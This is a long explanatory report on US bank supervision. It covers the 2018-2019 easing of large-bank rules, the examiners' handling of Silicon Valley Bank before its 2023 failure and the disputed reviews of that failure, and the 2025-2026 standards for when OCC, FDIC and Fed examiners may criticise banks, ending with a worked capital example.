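In July 2018, two months after the Act, the Fed raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision of large banks from $50 billion to $100 billion. The change matched the new law's thresholds, but the Fed itself decided where to send its examiners. A bank with $80 billion in assets therefore moved to a programme with lighter expectations more than a year before the agencies finished the new rules.

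The new thresholds also affected how examiners treated banks just below them. In October 2019 Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, asked how the Fed would supervise a bank with $97 billion in assets. Staff said examiners would ask the bank how it was preparing if it planned to grow past $100 billion, but not otherwise. In practice some examiners hesitated even with growing banks. They later told the Fed that senior officials had worried about supervisors "pulling forward" the tougher standards before a bank reached the threshold.

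#### Guidance and the qualitative objection

In September 2018 the agencies issued a joint statement confirming that supervisory guidance does not bind banks. People in the industry called it "guidance on guidance". The Fed adopted it as a formal rule in April 2021.

The agencies had long accepted the principle, and had relied on it when they defended their leveraged lending guidance to the GAO. But the way examiners argued could change. If a bank arranged a loan at seven times the borrower's earnings, an examiner could not object just because it exceeded the benchmark of six. She had to explain why the loan was risky. This protects banks from rules that nobody has formally adopted, but it also makes more work for examiners and gives banks more room to disagree.

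In March 2019 the Fed gave up, for most firms, its power to reject a capital plan over weak models or controls (the "qualitative objection"). Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, criticised the Fed in *Deregulation at the Powell Fed* for removing its own power to stop badly managed banks from paying out capital. Examiners could still criticise the same weaknesses through ratings and matters requiring attention (MRAs), but only in private.

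#### Quarles's case for due process

Quarles thought supervision should be more open and predictable. An agency that writes a rule must tell the public what it plans and justify its decision. At the October 2019 meeting he described this notice as the public's first protection before "the consequential decision to impose or remove a regulatory burden". A bank that receives an MRA has no such protection, although the MRA may cost it as much as a new rule would.

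He set out remedies in a speech in January 2020. According to Reg Report's *Quarles outlines multi-faceted approach for addressing ‘transparency, clarity’ in bank supervision* (2020), he wanted the Fed to:

- limit MRAs to violations of law or regulation and "material safety and soundness issues", a term it would define carefully;
- let examiners raise less pressing concerns as "supervisory recommendations";
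- routinely have someone independent review important guidance and messages to banks.

The recommendations would have served much the same purpose as the observations that the Fed abolished in 2013. Much would depend on what counted as "material". A weak control that has not yet cost a bank any money is easy to label a minor concern, and the bank would then be free to leave it unfixed.

#### What examiners said they were told

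The best evidence of how behaviour changed comes from the Fed's interviews with its own staff after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The *Executive Summary* of the Fed's review of the failure reports that staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion, and show due process before acting. No formal policy required this, and staff picked it up from internal discussions and from watching their superiors.

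Supervisors responded by gathering more evidence before they issued findings or sought enforcement action. This caused delays, and sometimes they did not act at all. In 2021, for example, they told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an informal agreement about its information technology, then dropped the agreement because they felt policymakers would not pursue it at the time.

Quarles wanted supervision to be more transparent, but this part of the change was almost invisible from outside. The 2019 rules went through public comment, and Brainard published her objections with figures. But no document set out the higher burden of proof, so nobody outside the Fed could comment on it.

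These interviews are limited evidence, because Fed staff who supervised a failed bank have a reason to blame pressure from above, and the Fed conducted the review under a different Vice Chair for Supervision. Other things also slowed examiners. From 2016 to 2022, the banking sector's assets grew by 37% while the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3%, and the Fed paused some examinations when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020. The review described the effect of the policy changes on supervision of Silicon Valley Bank as hard to judge, but concluded from the records and interviews that they had played a part.

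## What did the 2023 bank failures show about supervision?

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed in the spring of 2023. Before then, only one larger US bank had failed. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is the best documented, because the Fed published confidential records of its supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, then the Vice Chair for Supervision, led the Fed's review, which came out seven weeks after the failure. Examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to make it fix them. Later reviewers mostly agree on this but disagree about the cause.

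### How the bank became fragile

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology and life-science companies and their investors. While interest rates were low, investors put large sums into start-ups, which deposited the money at the bank. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a chapter of Barr's review.

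Most of this money was above the $250,000 that the FDIC insures for each depositor. Another chapter, the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, reports that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 41% at similar large banks. Many customers also shared the same investors, so news of trouble could reach them all at once.

The bank put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. These bonds rarely default, but their price falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. The bank's largest bond portfolio had an average duration of 6.2 years, which means it would lose roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point that rates rose. The portfolio totaled $98 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), so each point would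 cost the bank about $6 billion. The bank had only $15.5 billion of equity at the end of 2022.

The Fed raised short-term rates by more than four points in 2022, and long-term rates rose too. By the end of the year the bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses against $16 billion of equity, according to a University of Pennsylvania case study (2024), so selling the bonds would have wiped out almost all its equity. Its accounts looked healthy because a bank can record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. Its main capital ratio was 12%, above the 10% average for its peers.

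Managers made the problem worse. The bank had broken its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by assuming depositors would stay longer, which lowered the risk in its model without changing its balance sheet. It also removed hedges against rising rates because its managers were more worried that rates would fall.

The bank's share of uninsured deposits was more unusual than its bond losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* cites a study in which 10% of banks had larger unrealised losses and 10% had less capital, but only 1% had a higher share of uninsured deposits. An examiner had to consider the bond losses and the uninsured deposits together to see how fragile the bank was.

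### Satisfactory ratings until 2022

Until 2021 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank under its programme for regional banks, with a team of about eight. Examiners generally came from a pool that covered regional and community banks. The Federal Reserve reports that the hours they spent on the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. According to its *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a single examiner covered interest-rate risk, and sometimes also liquidity and the bank's models, in two or three weeks.

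The bank's overall CAMELS rating was 2 (satisfactory) every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity rating was 1, the best possible. But examiners wrote to the bank in 2019 that its risk management still needed significant work, and in 2020 that its independent risk staff lacked authority and resources. They left the ratings unchanged because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet led to losses. They also relied on a standard measure of stable funding that counted the bank's large uninsured accounts as dependable.

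In February 2021 the bank passed $100 billion in assets and moved to the Fed's programme for large banks. The Fed had no plan for the handover. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people in March, Board staff in Washington approved them in June, and the new team took over in July. It examined liquidity first and issued six findings in November. The bank had fallen short of guidance that applies to banks of every size, so the earlier team could have criticised the same weaknesses.

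That autumn the new team also considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. Supervisors in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. Board staff let them delay the rating by six months. In May 2022, after another examination, the team issued three MRIAs on the board of directors, the risk-management programme and internal audit. It cut the overall rating from 2 to 3 in August.

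### The 31 open findings

When the bank failed it had 31 open MRAs and MRIAs, about three times as many as its peers. Sorted by subject, the list that the Federal Reserve published looks like this:

| Subject | Open findings | Date issued |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 | June 2019 to December 2022 |
| Liquidity | 6 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk-management programme and internal audit | 3 | May 2022 |
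| Lending and credit losses | 3 | August 2021 and August 2022 |
| Vendors | 2 | February 2021 and January 2023 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | June 2022 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | November 2022 |

In their liquidity findings, supervisors criticised the bank's stress test, which relied on unsuitable comparisons with other banks and did not separate risky deposits from stable ones. The bank built a new test in response. From July 2022 a regulation required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, as measured by that test. By the end of August the bank was about $18 billion short.

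Managers called the 30-day gap "operational" because, they reasoned, the bank owned plenty of bonds but had not arranged enough ways to turn them into cash quickly. Supervisors accepted this, but Barr's reviewers concluded that the gap apparently breached the regulation and should have led to an MRIA. In October the bank changed two assumptions in the test, which cut the amount it needed by about $8 billion and $5 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to review them the following year.

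Examiners were slower still to act on interest-rate risk. They saw the bank break its own limit in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised their concerns only as advice or in conversation. The large-bank team discussed doing a full examination in 2022, then put it off until the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. It issued its only finding on the subject in November 2022, after the bank's income fell although its model had predicted a rise.

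The Fed had several warnings before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Fed's *Additional Topics* describes meetings of senior supervisors in September and October 2022 about banks' unrealised losses. In December the Fed's San Francisco team wrote a memo on how the bank would cope with a recession, noting that clients had already moved out $49 billion that year. In mid-February 2023 the Board received a briefing that used the bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

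### The run

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected over $100 billion more to leave on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of deposits in two days. In 2008 customers of Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, withdrew $19 billion over 16 days.

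A bank must pledge collateral before it can borrow from the Fed. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little and had not tested the process in 2022, and it could not move its bonds to the Fed in time to meet withdrawals. California's bank regulator closed it on the morning of March 10, 2023. In May, the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

Supervisors had planned an informal agreement with the bank since the August downgrade, and more than seven months later it was still a draft. They had also decided to downgrade the bank for its interest-rate risk but had not sent the letter.

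### Did looser policy cause the failure?

In his review, Barr blames the bank's managers first, and then its supervisors. More contentiously, he concludes that the 2019 tailoring rules, together with a change in the stance of supervision, "impeded effective supervision" of the bank. The claims about the rules and the stance rest on different evidence.

#### The rules

The old rules would have required the bank to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio. The Federal Reserve estimated that its liquid assets would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The old rules would also have required the bank to count losses on some of its bonds, which would have reduced its reported capital by $1.9 billion.

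These numbers suggest that the old rules would have forced the bank to act sooner, but not that it would have survived. The $1.9 billion is small beside total losses of about $15 billion because even the old rules left out losses on bonds that a bank intended to hold to maturity. The liquidity ratio also doesn't account for most of a bank's deposits leaving in two days. The reviewers acknowledged that the bank might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid the tougher rules. They wrote that higher standards "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

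American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argued that the Fed had wrongly blamed the 2018 reforms instead of inflation and its own interest-rate increases. Rising rates did cause the bond losses, but banks have to manage that risk, and most got through the same increases.

The change in who supervised Silicon Valley Bank probably mattered more than either ratio. The bank had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018, enough for the Fed's large-bank programme under the old threshold. The higher threshold delayed its move to the programme by at least three years. The large-bank team found basic failings in liquidity management within a few months of arriving. A similar team in 2018 or 2019 might have found them before the bank tripled in size.

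#### The change in stance

The claim about stance depends mostly on the Fed's interviews with its own staff. Many of those interviewed linked a specific decision, the postponed downgrade of late 2021, to the view that supervisors, not banks, had the burden of proof. They also cited concerns about due process and a reluctance to overturn a recent rating.

bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's conclusions on this point its most interesting and its "most nebulous". There are several reasons to doubt that the change in stance explains most of the delay:

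- The bank's CAMELS ratings in March 2017, before the 2018 law and before Randal Quarles became Vice Chair for Supervision, were identical to those of May 2021. Examiners had overrated its liquidity before the stance changed.
- Supervisors had been slow before, as inspectors general found at smaller banks after the 2008 crisis and David Beim found at the New York Fed.
- The Fed's structure encouraged delay. Reserve Banks had the authority to set ratings but usually sought agreement from Board staff, who also graded the Reserve Banks' work. Those staff had rated San Francisco's supervision "strong" or "effective" every year since 2019.
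- Barr took over from Quarles in July 2022, as KQED reported, so the slow drafting of the informal agreement happened mostly in his own term. Habits can outlast the person who encouraged them, however, so this counts only a little against his claim.

The review also studied only one bank. To measure the effect of the new stance, researchers would need to compare how quickly examiners acted at many banks before and after 2018, including banks that survived. The Fed's reviewers said it is "quite difficult" to separate the causes of a single event. The change in stance probably slowed supervisors who were already slow, but nobody has shown by how much.

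### What the other official reviewers found

The Fed's inspector general had to investigate because the failure caused a large loss to the insurance fund. In September 2023, the inspector general found that the regional-bank team did not adapt as the bank grew, that the Fed handled the move to the large-bank programme badly, and that examiners should have looked much harder at how rising rates affected the bank's bonds. The Board agreed to all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

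The inspector general attributed the first failing to the looser framework of 2018 and 2019, too few examiners and hours, a lack of experience with large banks, and the pause in examinations during the pandemic. The law firm Davis Polk contrasted this report with Barr's, which it said had traced the staff's omissions to just two root causes, tailoring and the change in stance. But both sides of the argument can quote the inspector general's report, because it includes the looser framework among the causes.

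In its March 2024 report on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, *Bank Supervision: More Timely Escalation of Supervisory Action Needed*, the GAO urged the Fed to give examiners clearer procedures for deciding when to escalate. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that two of the three government reviews had explicitly blamed the looser policies. She cited the Fed's and the inspector general's reviews, but not the GAO's.

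The FDIC, not the Fed, supervised Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. According to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*, the FDIC's own review blamed Signature's directors and managers for pursuing rapid growth. The FDIC also conceded that it could have acted sooner and more forcefully, and that it had trouble staffing its examinations of the bank. Slow escalation was therefore not limited to the San Francisco Fed, or to the Fed as a whole. Quarles's policies may still have contributed, because the FDIC had joined in some of the changes of that period, such as the 2018 statement on guidance.

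### Did examiners look at the wrong things?

Some critics draw nearly the opposite lesson from Barr's. They point out that examiners had criticised the bank dozens of times, but argue that the examiners focused on procedures while the bank's finances deteriorated. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that bank supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". He wanted examiners to use their existing powers on the risks that cause banks to fail, and thought tougher supervision or more rules would not fix the problem.

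Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that anyone could see the bank's condition in the accounts it filed with regulators each quarter, without a stress test or complex model. He said nearly all the corrections that supervisors demanded concerned the bank's processes, not its exposure to withdrawals and interest rates. The losses were public, as he said, but professional investors with the same figures mostly missed the danger. On 1 March 2023, 12 stock analysts rated the bank's parent a "buy", 11 a "hold" and only one a "sell".

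The open findings give this criticism a good deal of support. Of the 31, 15 concern technology and vendors and one concerns interest-rate risk. Barr's reviewers conceded part of the point. The Federal Reserve wrote that supervisors had been "overly focused on oversight requirements rather than the underlying risks". The inspector general also noted that large-bank supervisors tended to concentrate on risk management and its processes, and recommended giving more weight to financial indicators.

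The liquidity findings show the limits of the argument. They criticised the bank's process, specifically how it designed a stress test and grouped its deposits. But when the bank corrected the test, it revealed a shortfall of billions of dollars, so criticising the process had exposed the financial risk. Supervisors then knew the size of the shortfall but treated it as an operational matter.

The interest-rate failure fits both readings. Examiners gave the subject too little time, as the critics say, but they also saw the bank exceed its limit three years running and chose the mildest response available. If they had been told to concentrate on financial risk, they might have examined the bonds earlier. The OCC and FDIC say their 2026 standard would have let examiners criticise a bank in this position. Examiners had already found the liquidity shortfall, so a better choice of subjects would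 not have helped with it.

### Bowman's outside review

Michelle Bowman began calling for an independent review in 2023, when she was a Fed governor. She said the Fed's internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). She wanted the results before the Fed tightened any rules.

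The Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision commissioned an independent review of the 2023 bank failures. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported in March that the Fed had hired an outside consultancy, Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that internal staff had conducted the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. It says the new review is "not about assigning blame" and will look for the shortcomings that kept the Fed from acting promptly.

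Democratic senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal questioned Starling's independence in a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They pointed out that Quarles had chaired the firm's recent report on bank supervision, which attributed the 2023 failures largely to poor governance and culture at banks. They called the new review a "partisan sham" and asked Bowman to end it. In July Warren asked the Fed's inspector general to investigate how the Fed had awarded the contract. Citing Politico, she wrote that Starling had struggled to reach former officials and obtain documents, and had asked to extend its work to January 2027.

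Bowman announced preliminary results of the review on 18 September 2026. She thought they supported her call for new reporting practices among Fed supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). She returned to the subject in a speech on 14 October (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervisory modernization*). In another speech in late November, she said that supervisors had identified the bank's vulnerabilities but failed to address them in time (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*). She cited the review again in testimony that the Fed published on 30 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*). Starling does not appear to have published a final report by early December.

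So far the outside review supports one of Barr's main conclusions, that supervisors saw the bank's problems but did not get it to fix them quickly enough. Barr took this as a reason for more forceful supervision and stronger rules. Bowman draws a different lesson, and her regrouping of the Fed's examiners puts one leader in charge of each region. That might reduce the delays caused by seeking consensus, because it would be clearer who has to decide.

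She also plans to raise the asset thresholds at which tougher standards begin, as Berry reported. This plan is harder to reconcile with what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where raising the threshold in 2018 kept experienced examiners away for three years.

Neither Barr nor Bowman is a neutral judge. Barr's review criticised his predecessor's policies. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules and then chose a firm with ties to the man who designed them. The published supervisory records are better evidence than either official's account, because examiners wrote them before anyone knew the bank would fail.

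### What supervisors tried in 2023 and 2024

Barr said after the failure that the Fed had to improve the "speed, force, and agility" of its supervision, a phrase that the Washington Examiner's *'Unflinching' Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank's downfall* (2023) quoted. His reviewers suggested how it might do so:

- Examine a fast-growing bank thoroughly before it joins the large-bank programme.
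- Require more capital or liquidity from a bank with serious weaknesses in risk management, or restrict its activities, while it makes repairs.
- Ask examiners to imagine how a bank might fail and work backwards to the causes.
- Collect more detail about which depositors could leave together.

The Federal Reserve noted that it could do all of this under its existing authority. The second idea would have made the most difference at Silicon Valley Bank. When supervisors issued the three MRIAs in May 2022, they asked for plans and assessments within 90 days, but the bank could keep taking the same risks in the meantime. A temporary limit on its risk-taking would have given the bank a reason to hurry and left it with less to lose if the fixes took too long.

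The inspector general's recommendations addressed some of the same problems. They included involving large-bank supervisors before a growing bank crosses the threshold, and writing down the steps and timetable for the handover. These administrative changes are modest, but they address a failure clearly documented in the records.

The OCC went further in May 2023, when it revised its enforcement manual to cover banks with "persistent weaknesses". Signs of these included an overall or management rating of 3 or worse for more than three years, failure to complete the corrections in a formal order on time, and several enforcement actions within three years. The OCC said it would generally consider tougher measures against such a bank, including limits on growth, new activities or dividends, and requirements to hold extra capital or liquidity. If the bank still did not improve, the OCC might require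 it to sell or close parts of its business.

This policy made it clearer to banks what would happen if they did nothing. But it would not have applied to Silicon Valley Bank, which had a satisfactory rating until August 2022 and failed seven months later, well before it could have had a poor rating for three years. Measures for persistent weakness work only if examiners first acknowledge that a bank is weak.

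It is hard to tell how much stricter supervision became in practice. Bowman said in 2025 that two-thirds of the largest institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, even though the vast majority met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity. Under the rating scale at the time, one deficient mark for governance was enough to put a large banking group in that category. The figure shows that supervisors were willing to give low ratings to banks with sound finances, but some of those ratings reflected older problems, so it doesn't show that supervisors had become stricter since the failures. The number of open findings is also inconclusive, because it can rise either when examiners issue more findings or when they take longer to close them.

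The formal changes were small. Congress did not amend the 2018 law, and the four categories set in 2019 stayed in force. Most of what Barr wanted depended on examiners acting sooner and senior officials supporting them when they did. Bowman saw the low ratings of 2024 as a sign that supervisors were again focusing on the wrong things, and she set out to change both the ratings and the grounds for criticizing banks.

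## What may examiners criticise under the standards of 2025 and 2026?

The federal banking agencies changed the grounds for criticising banks in late October 2025. On 29 October, senior Fed staff told examiners in a memo to concentrate on material financial risk, meaning a risk of significant harm to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. The next day, the OCC and FDIC proposed a joint rule with the same aim. They completed it on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. The Fed did not join them, but it issued a more detailed memo in April 2026. Whether an examiner may criticise a given weakness now depends partly on which agency supervises the bank.

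### The standard from 1966

Congress never defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", so some courts have used a definition by John Horne, who in 1966 chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the supervisor of savings institutions. Congress was then about to give the agencies power to order banks to stop dangerous practices. Members read his definition into the record of both chambers, according to the preamble to the new rule in the Federal Register (2026).

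Under the Horne standard, the practice must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation". If the bank continues it, the "possible consequences" must also include abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the agencies that insure deposits. Because the harm only has to be possible, an examiner can object to a reckless loan while the borrower is still paying.

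Some courts have required more. Supporters of a narrower standard cited decisions that referred to abnormal risk to a bank's financial stability, or to practices that threaten its "financial integrity". The OCC and FDIC wanted a single national standard and wrote one that falls between these readings.

### The OCC and FDIC rule

#### Unsafe or unsound practices

The two agencies kept Horne's requirement that the practice be imprudent but made the other condition harder to meet. Continuing the practice must now be "likely" to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies can also act if the practice has already done material harm. Harm to shareholders alone is no longer enough.

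Several commenters on the proposal asked what "likely" meant. The agencies answered that the chance of harm must be more than speculative or merely possible, but they declined to require a chance above 50%. They also set no period within which the harm must occur. Two examiners might therefore reasonably disagree about whether a 30% chance of serious loss qualifies.

The imprudence requirement protects banks that take ordinary business risks and lose. Two commenters wanted to remove it, and the agencies replied that a bank could then be liable for any risk that might hurt it, however carefully it managed that risk. The agencies agreed with banks that falling short of best practice is not imprudent, but said they could still call a widespread practice imprudent. This matters because banks often make the same mistake at the same time, as many did with mortgages before 2008.

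The reference to the insurance fund covers banks that look healthy until something goes wrong. For example, a bank with no backup source of cash may be fine in a normal year, but it is more likely to fail in a run and cause the fund a loss.

#### Matters requiring attention

An examiner needs less evidence for an MRA. The practice must still be imprudent, but the examiner only has to show that it "could reasonably be expected" to cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, which need not be the most probable ones. For example, she can ask what a rise in interest rates would do to the bank even if rates might also plausibly fall or stay where they are, provided she has facts to show that a rise is plausible.

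Examiners can also issue an MRA when a bank has broken a banking law, even if the violation does no financial harm. The agencies intend to do this only for "substantive" violations, which are those that:

- form a pattern or are widespread in the bank or a business line;
- have more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, its records or its customers;
- require more than minimal repayments to the people affected;
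- involve misconduct or self-dealing by insiders.

This limit appears in the agencies' explanation of the rule, but the rule's text allows an MRA for any actual violation. The bank must already have broken the law, so an examiner who expects a violation next month cannot use this ground.

The law in question must also concern banking. Laws on money laundering and consumer protection count, but zoning and environmental laws do not. The agencies also say that a regulation on sending tax forms to depositors counts, but one on sending them to the bank's own employees does not. A bank does not violate the law by departing from guidelines, such as the agencies' own on safety and soundness. The OCC's heightened standards of 2014 are also guidelines, so departing from them presumably cannot justify an MRA unless it threatens material harm.

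#### Observations

If a weakness falls short of the MRA standard, the examiner can make a supervisory observation. Managers do not have to tell the board about it, write a plan or fix anything. Examiners are not allowed to track whether the bank responds, or to turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for several years. They can do so only if the bank or its surroundings change enough that the weakness meets the MRA standard.

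Banks still have some reason to listen, because the agencies can use the facts behind an observation to support a lower rating.

#### Individual bankers

The proposed rule covered individual bankers as well as banks. Critics pointed out that one employee can rarely do material harm to a very large bank, so a loan officer there who failed to check borrowers properly might escape punishment, move to a smaller bank and do it again. The agencies accepted this and removed individuals from the final rule. They still judge bankers by the older standards, so a reckless loan might be an unsafe practice by the banker who made it but not by the bank.

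### The Fed's memos

When Aiken and Williams wrote to Fed staff in October 2025, they had not yet settled the tests for an MRA or for enforcement action. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, supplied them in April:

- For an MRA or MRIA based on a threat to safety and soundness, staff must find a deficiency that would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition if the bank did not fix it in time.
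- For enforcement action over an unsafe or unsound practice, staff must find that it would create "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm".

Harm that has already happened can also justify either step if it is serious enough. Guynn and Williams define "abnormal" as "substantially higher than normal or significant". They presumably mean well above the level that justifies an MRA, but the phrase could also mean that anything significant is abnormal, which would make the two tests the same.

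Staff must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm in good faith, with enough evidence to make the estimates plausible. The OCC and FDIC decided not to require numerical estimates from their examiners. The Fed is developing quantitative tests, and its April memo gives two results that would clearly be significant harm. The first is a loss that would leave the bank below "well capitalised", the top legal category for bank capital, with its assets valued either at cost or at market prices. The second is a large outflow of cash or liquid assets within a short time.

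Other kinds of harm can qualify. The Vice Chair for Supervision, or someone she appoints, can make exceptions to the probability and severity tests where the law allows. Much therefore still depends on the judgement of the Fed's leaders.

A bank can also avoid an MRA by finding a problem before the examiners do and promptly starting a reasonable repair. Examiners should normally treat such a problem as an observation. This gives banks a reason to look for their own weaknesses and admit to them. But an observation does not bind the bank, so examiners have less power to make it finish the repair.

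#### Checking repairs

Fed examiners used to check for themselves whether a bank had fixed a problem. They must now generally rely on the bank's own internal auditors to check. Examiners can still do their own checks if the bank has no internal audit team, or if that team is ineffective or has not checked the fix.

Examiners must also close a finding promptly once the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. In October they still had instructions to keep watching after closing a finding. Under the April memo, which omits this instruction, staff must issue a new finding or take stronger action if the repair fails.

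This saves time for both sides and shortens the list of open findings. It works well when a bank has good auditors, but a weak bank may also have weak auditors, and examiners have to discover that before they can stop relying on them.

#### Relying on other supervisors

When the Fed supervises a holding company whose bank is overseen by the OCC or FDIC, the law requires it to rely on that agency's work as far as possible. In October 2025, Aiken and Williams told staff not to examine such a bank themselves unless relying on the other agency was "impossible". Six months later, Guynn and Williams changed this to "not reasonably possible", which could let staff examine the bank when the other agency does not share its information in time.

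The memo also limits horizontal reviews, which now need the approval of the deputy director of supervision. When the Fed holds one, it must privately show the banks how they compare with each other.

Both changes reduce duplicated work, but they also leave fewer people to catch mistakes. If the OCC misses a weakness at a national bank, Fed examiners are now less likely to find it.

Examiners also face more scrutiny. They must describe each problem plainly enough for a typical bank employee to understand it, and their written reports must match what they told the bank at the final meeting. The Fed also encourages banks to report examiners who don't follow the new principles. A bank can use this to stop an examiner from making vague demands, but a cautious examiner might also drop a sound criticism to avoid a complaint.

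### The tests side by side

| Standard | What the bank did | Probability of harm | Seriousness of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne standard (1966) | Acted imprudently | Possible | Abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the insurance fund |
| OCC and FDIC: unsafe or unsound practice | Acted imprudently | Likely | Material harm to the bank's financial condition, or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund |
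| OCC and FDIC: MRA | Acted imprudently | Could reasonably be expected in foreseeable conditions | Same as for an unsafe or unsound practice |
| Fed: enforcement action | Acted or failed to act | Abnormal | Abnormal harm to the bank's financial condition |
| Fed: MRA or MRIA | Has a deficiency | Significant | Significant harm to the bank's financial condition |

The table leaves out violations of law, which can justify action on their own. It also leaves out harm that has already happened, for which examiners don't need to estimate a probability.

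The Fed's memo does not separately require imprudence. In principle, a Fed examiner could issue an MRA over a risk that most bankers consider normal, if the risk is a "deficiency" and the probable harm is large enough. An OCC examiner would first have to argue that taking that risk was imprudent, even though it was normal practice.

### A worked example

Suppose the Fed supervises a state-chartered bank with $100 billion in assets. Its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less, are $60 billion. The bank has $7.2 billion of Tier 1 capital, which absorbs losses first, and all of it is common equity. It also has $1.5 billion of Tier 2 capital, such as long-term debt that it repays only after its depositors and other creditors.

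#### How large a loss is significant?

A bank must meet four ratios to count as well capitalised. The table shows how much this bank could lose before it fell below each one, ignoring tax and assuming its risk-weighted assets stay the same.

| Ratio | Minimum | This bank | Loss that takes it to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital to total assets (the leverage ratio) | 5% | 7.2% | $2.32 billion |
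| Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets | 8% | 12% | $2.4 billion |
| Tier 1 and Tier 2 capital to risk-weighted assets | 10% | 14.5% | $2.7 billion |
| Common equity to risk-weighted assets | 6.5% | 12% | $3.3 billion |

The leverage ratio is the first to fail. A loss reduces both capital and assets, so if L is the loss in billions of dollars, the bank reaches the minimum when:

(7.2 − L) ÷ (100 − L) = 0.05

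This gives a loss of about $2.32 billion. Any larger loss clearly counts as significant harm under the Fed's memo. That is a high threshold, equal to almost a third of the bank's Tier 1 capital. A smaller loss might also count, but the examiner would have to show that without relying on this test.

The result depends on the Tier 2 capital. Without it, the bank would fall below the 10% ratio after losing only $1.2 billion.

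#### A bond portfolio

The bank owns $20 billion of long-term bonds, which lose about 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. It has no hedges, and its managers have let the position exceed the bank's own risk limit. If rates rose by two points, the bonds would lose about 12%, or $2.4 billion.

If the bank planned to keep the bonds until they matured, it would value them at cost and show no loss. If they were valued at market prices, the bank's leverage ratio would drop to 4.9%. The Fed's memo allows either measure, so the examiner can use market prices to show significant harm. She must also show a significant probability that rates will rise this far. Official forecasts of higher rates would help her, but if most forecasters expected rates to stay flat, the bank could argue that the risk was too remote.

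Enforcement action would be harder to justify. The $2.4 billion loss is just large enough to end the bank's well-capitalised status, so it is probably not "abnormal". A four-point rise in interest rates would cost the bank $4.8 billion and cut its leverage ratio to about 2.5%, which looks abnormal. But rates rarely rise that quickly, so the examiner would struggle to show an abnormal probability of such a loss.

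If the bank had a national charter, the OCC would supervise it under the joint rule. The bank exceeded its own limit without hedging, which is good evidence of imprudence. A two-point rise in rates is often reasonably foreseeable even when nobody predicts it, so an MRA would probably be justified. The OCC could call the position an unsafe or unsound practice only if serious harm was likely, perhaps because rates were already climbing. Under the Horne standard, the OCC could have acted without waiting for evidence that serious harm was likely.

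#### A weak access control

The same bank has left open some former employees' accounts on its payment system. The examiner estimates that a thief could use one to steal $50 million before the bank's daily checks revealed the theft. That is only 0.7% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, and less than a fortieth of the loss that would end its well-capitalised status.

Under the Fed's memo, the weakness would probably count as an observation. The examiner could issue an MRA if she had evidence that an attacker might shut down payments for days and cause a large outflow of deposits. She would be relying on the Fed's other example of significant harm.

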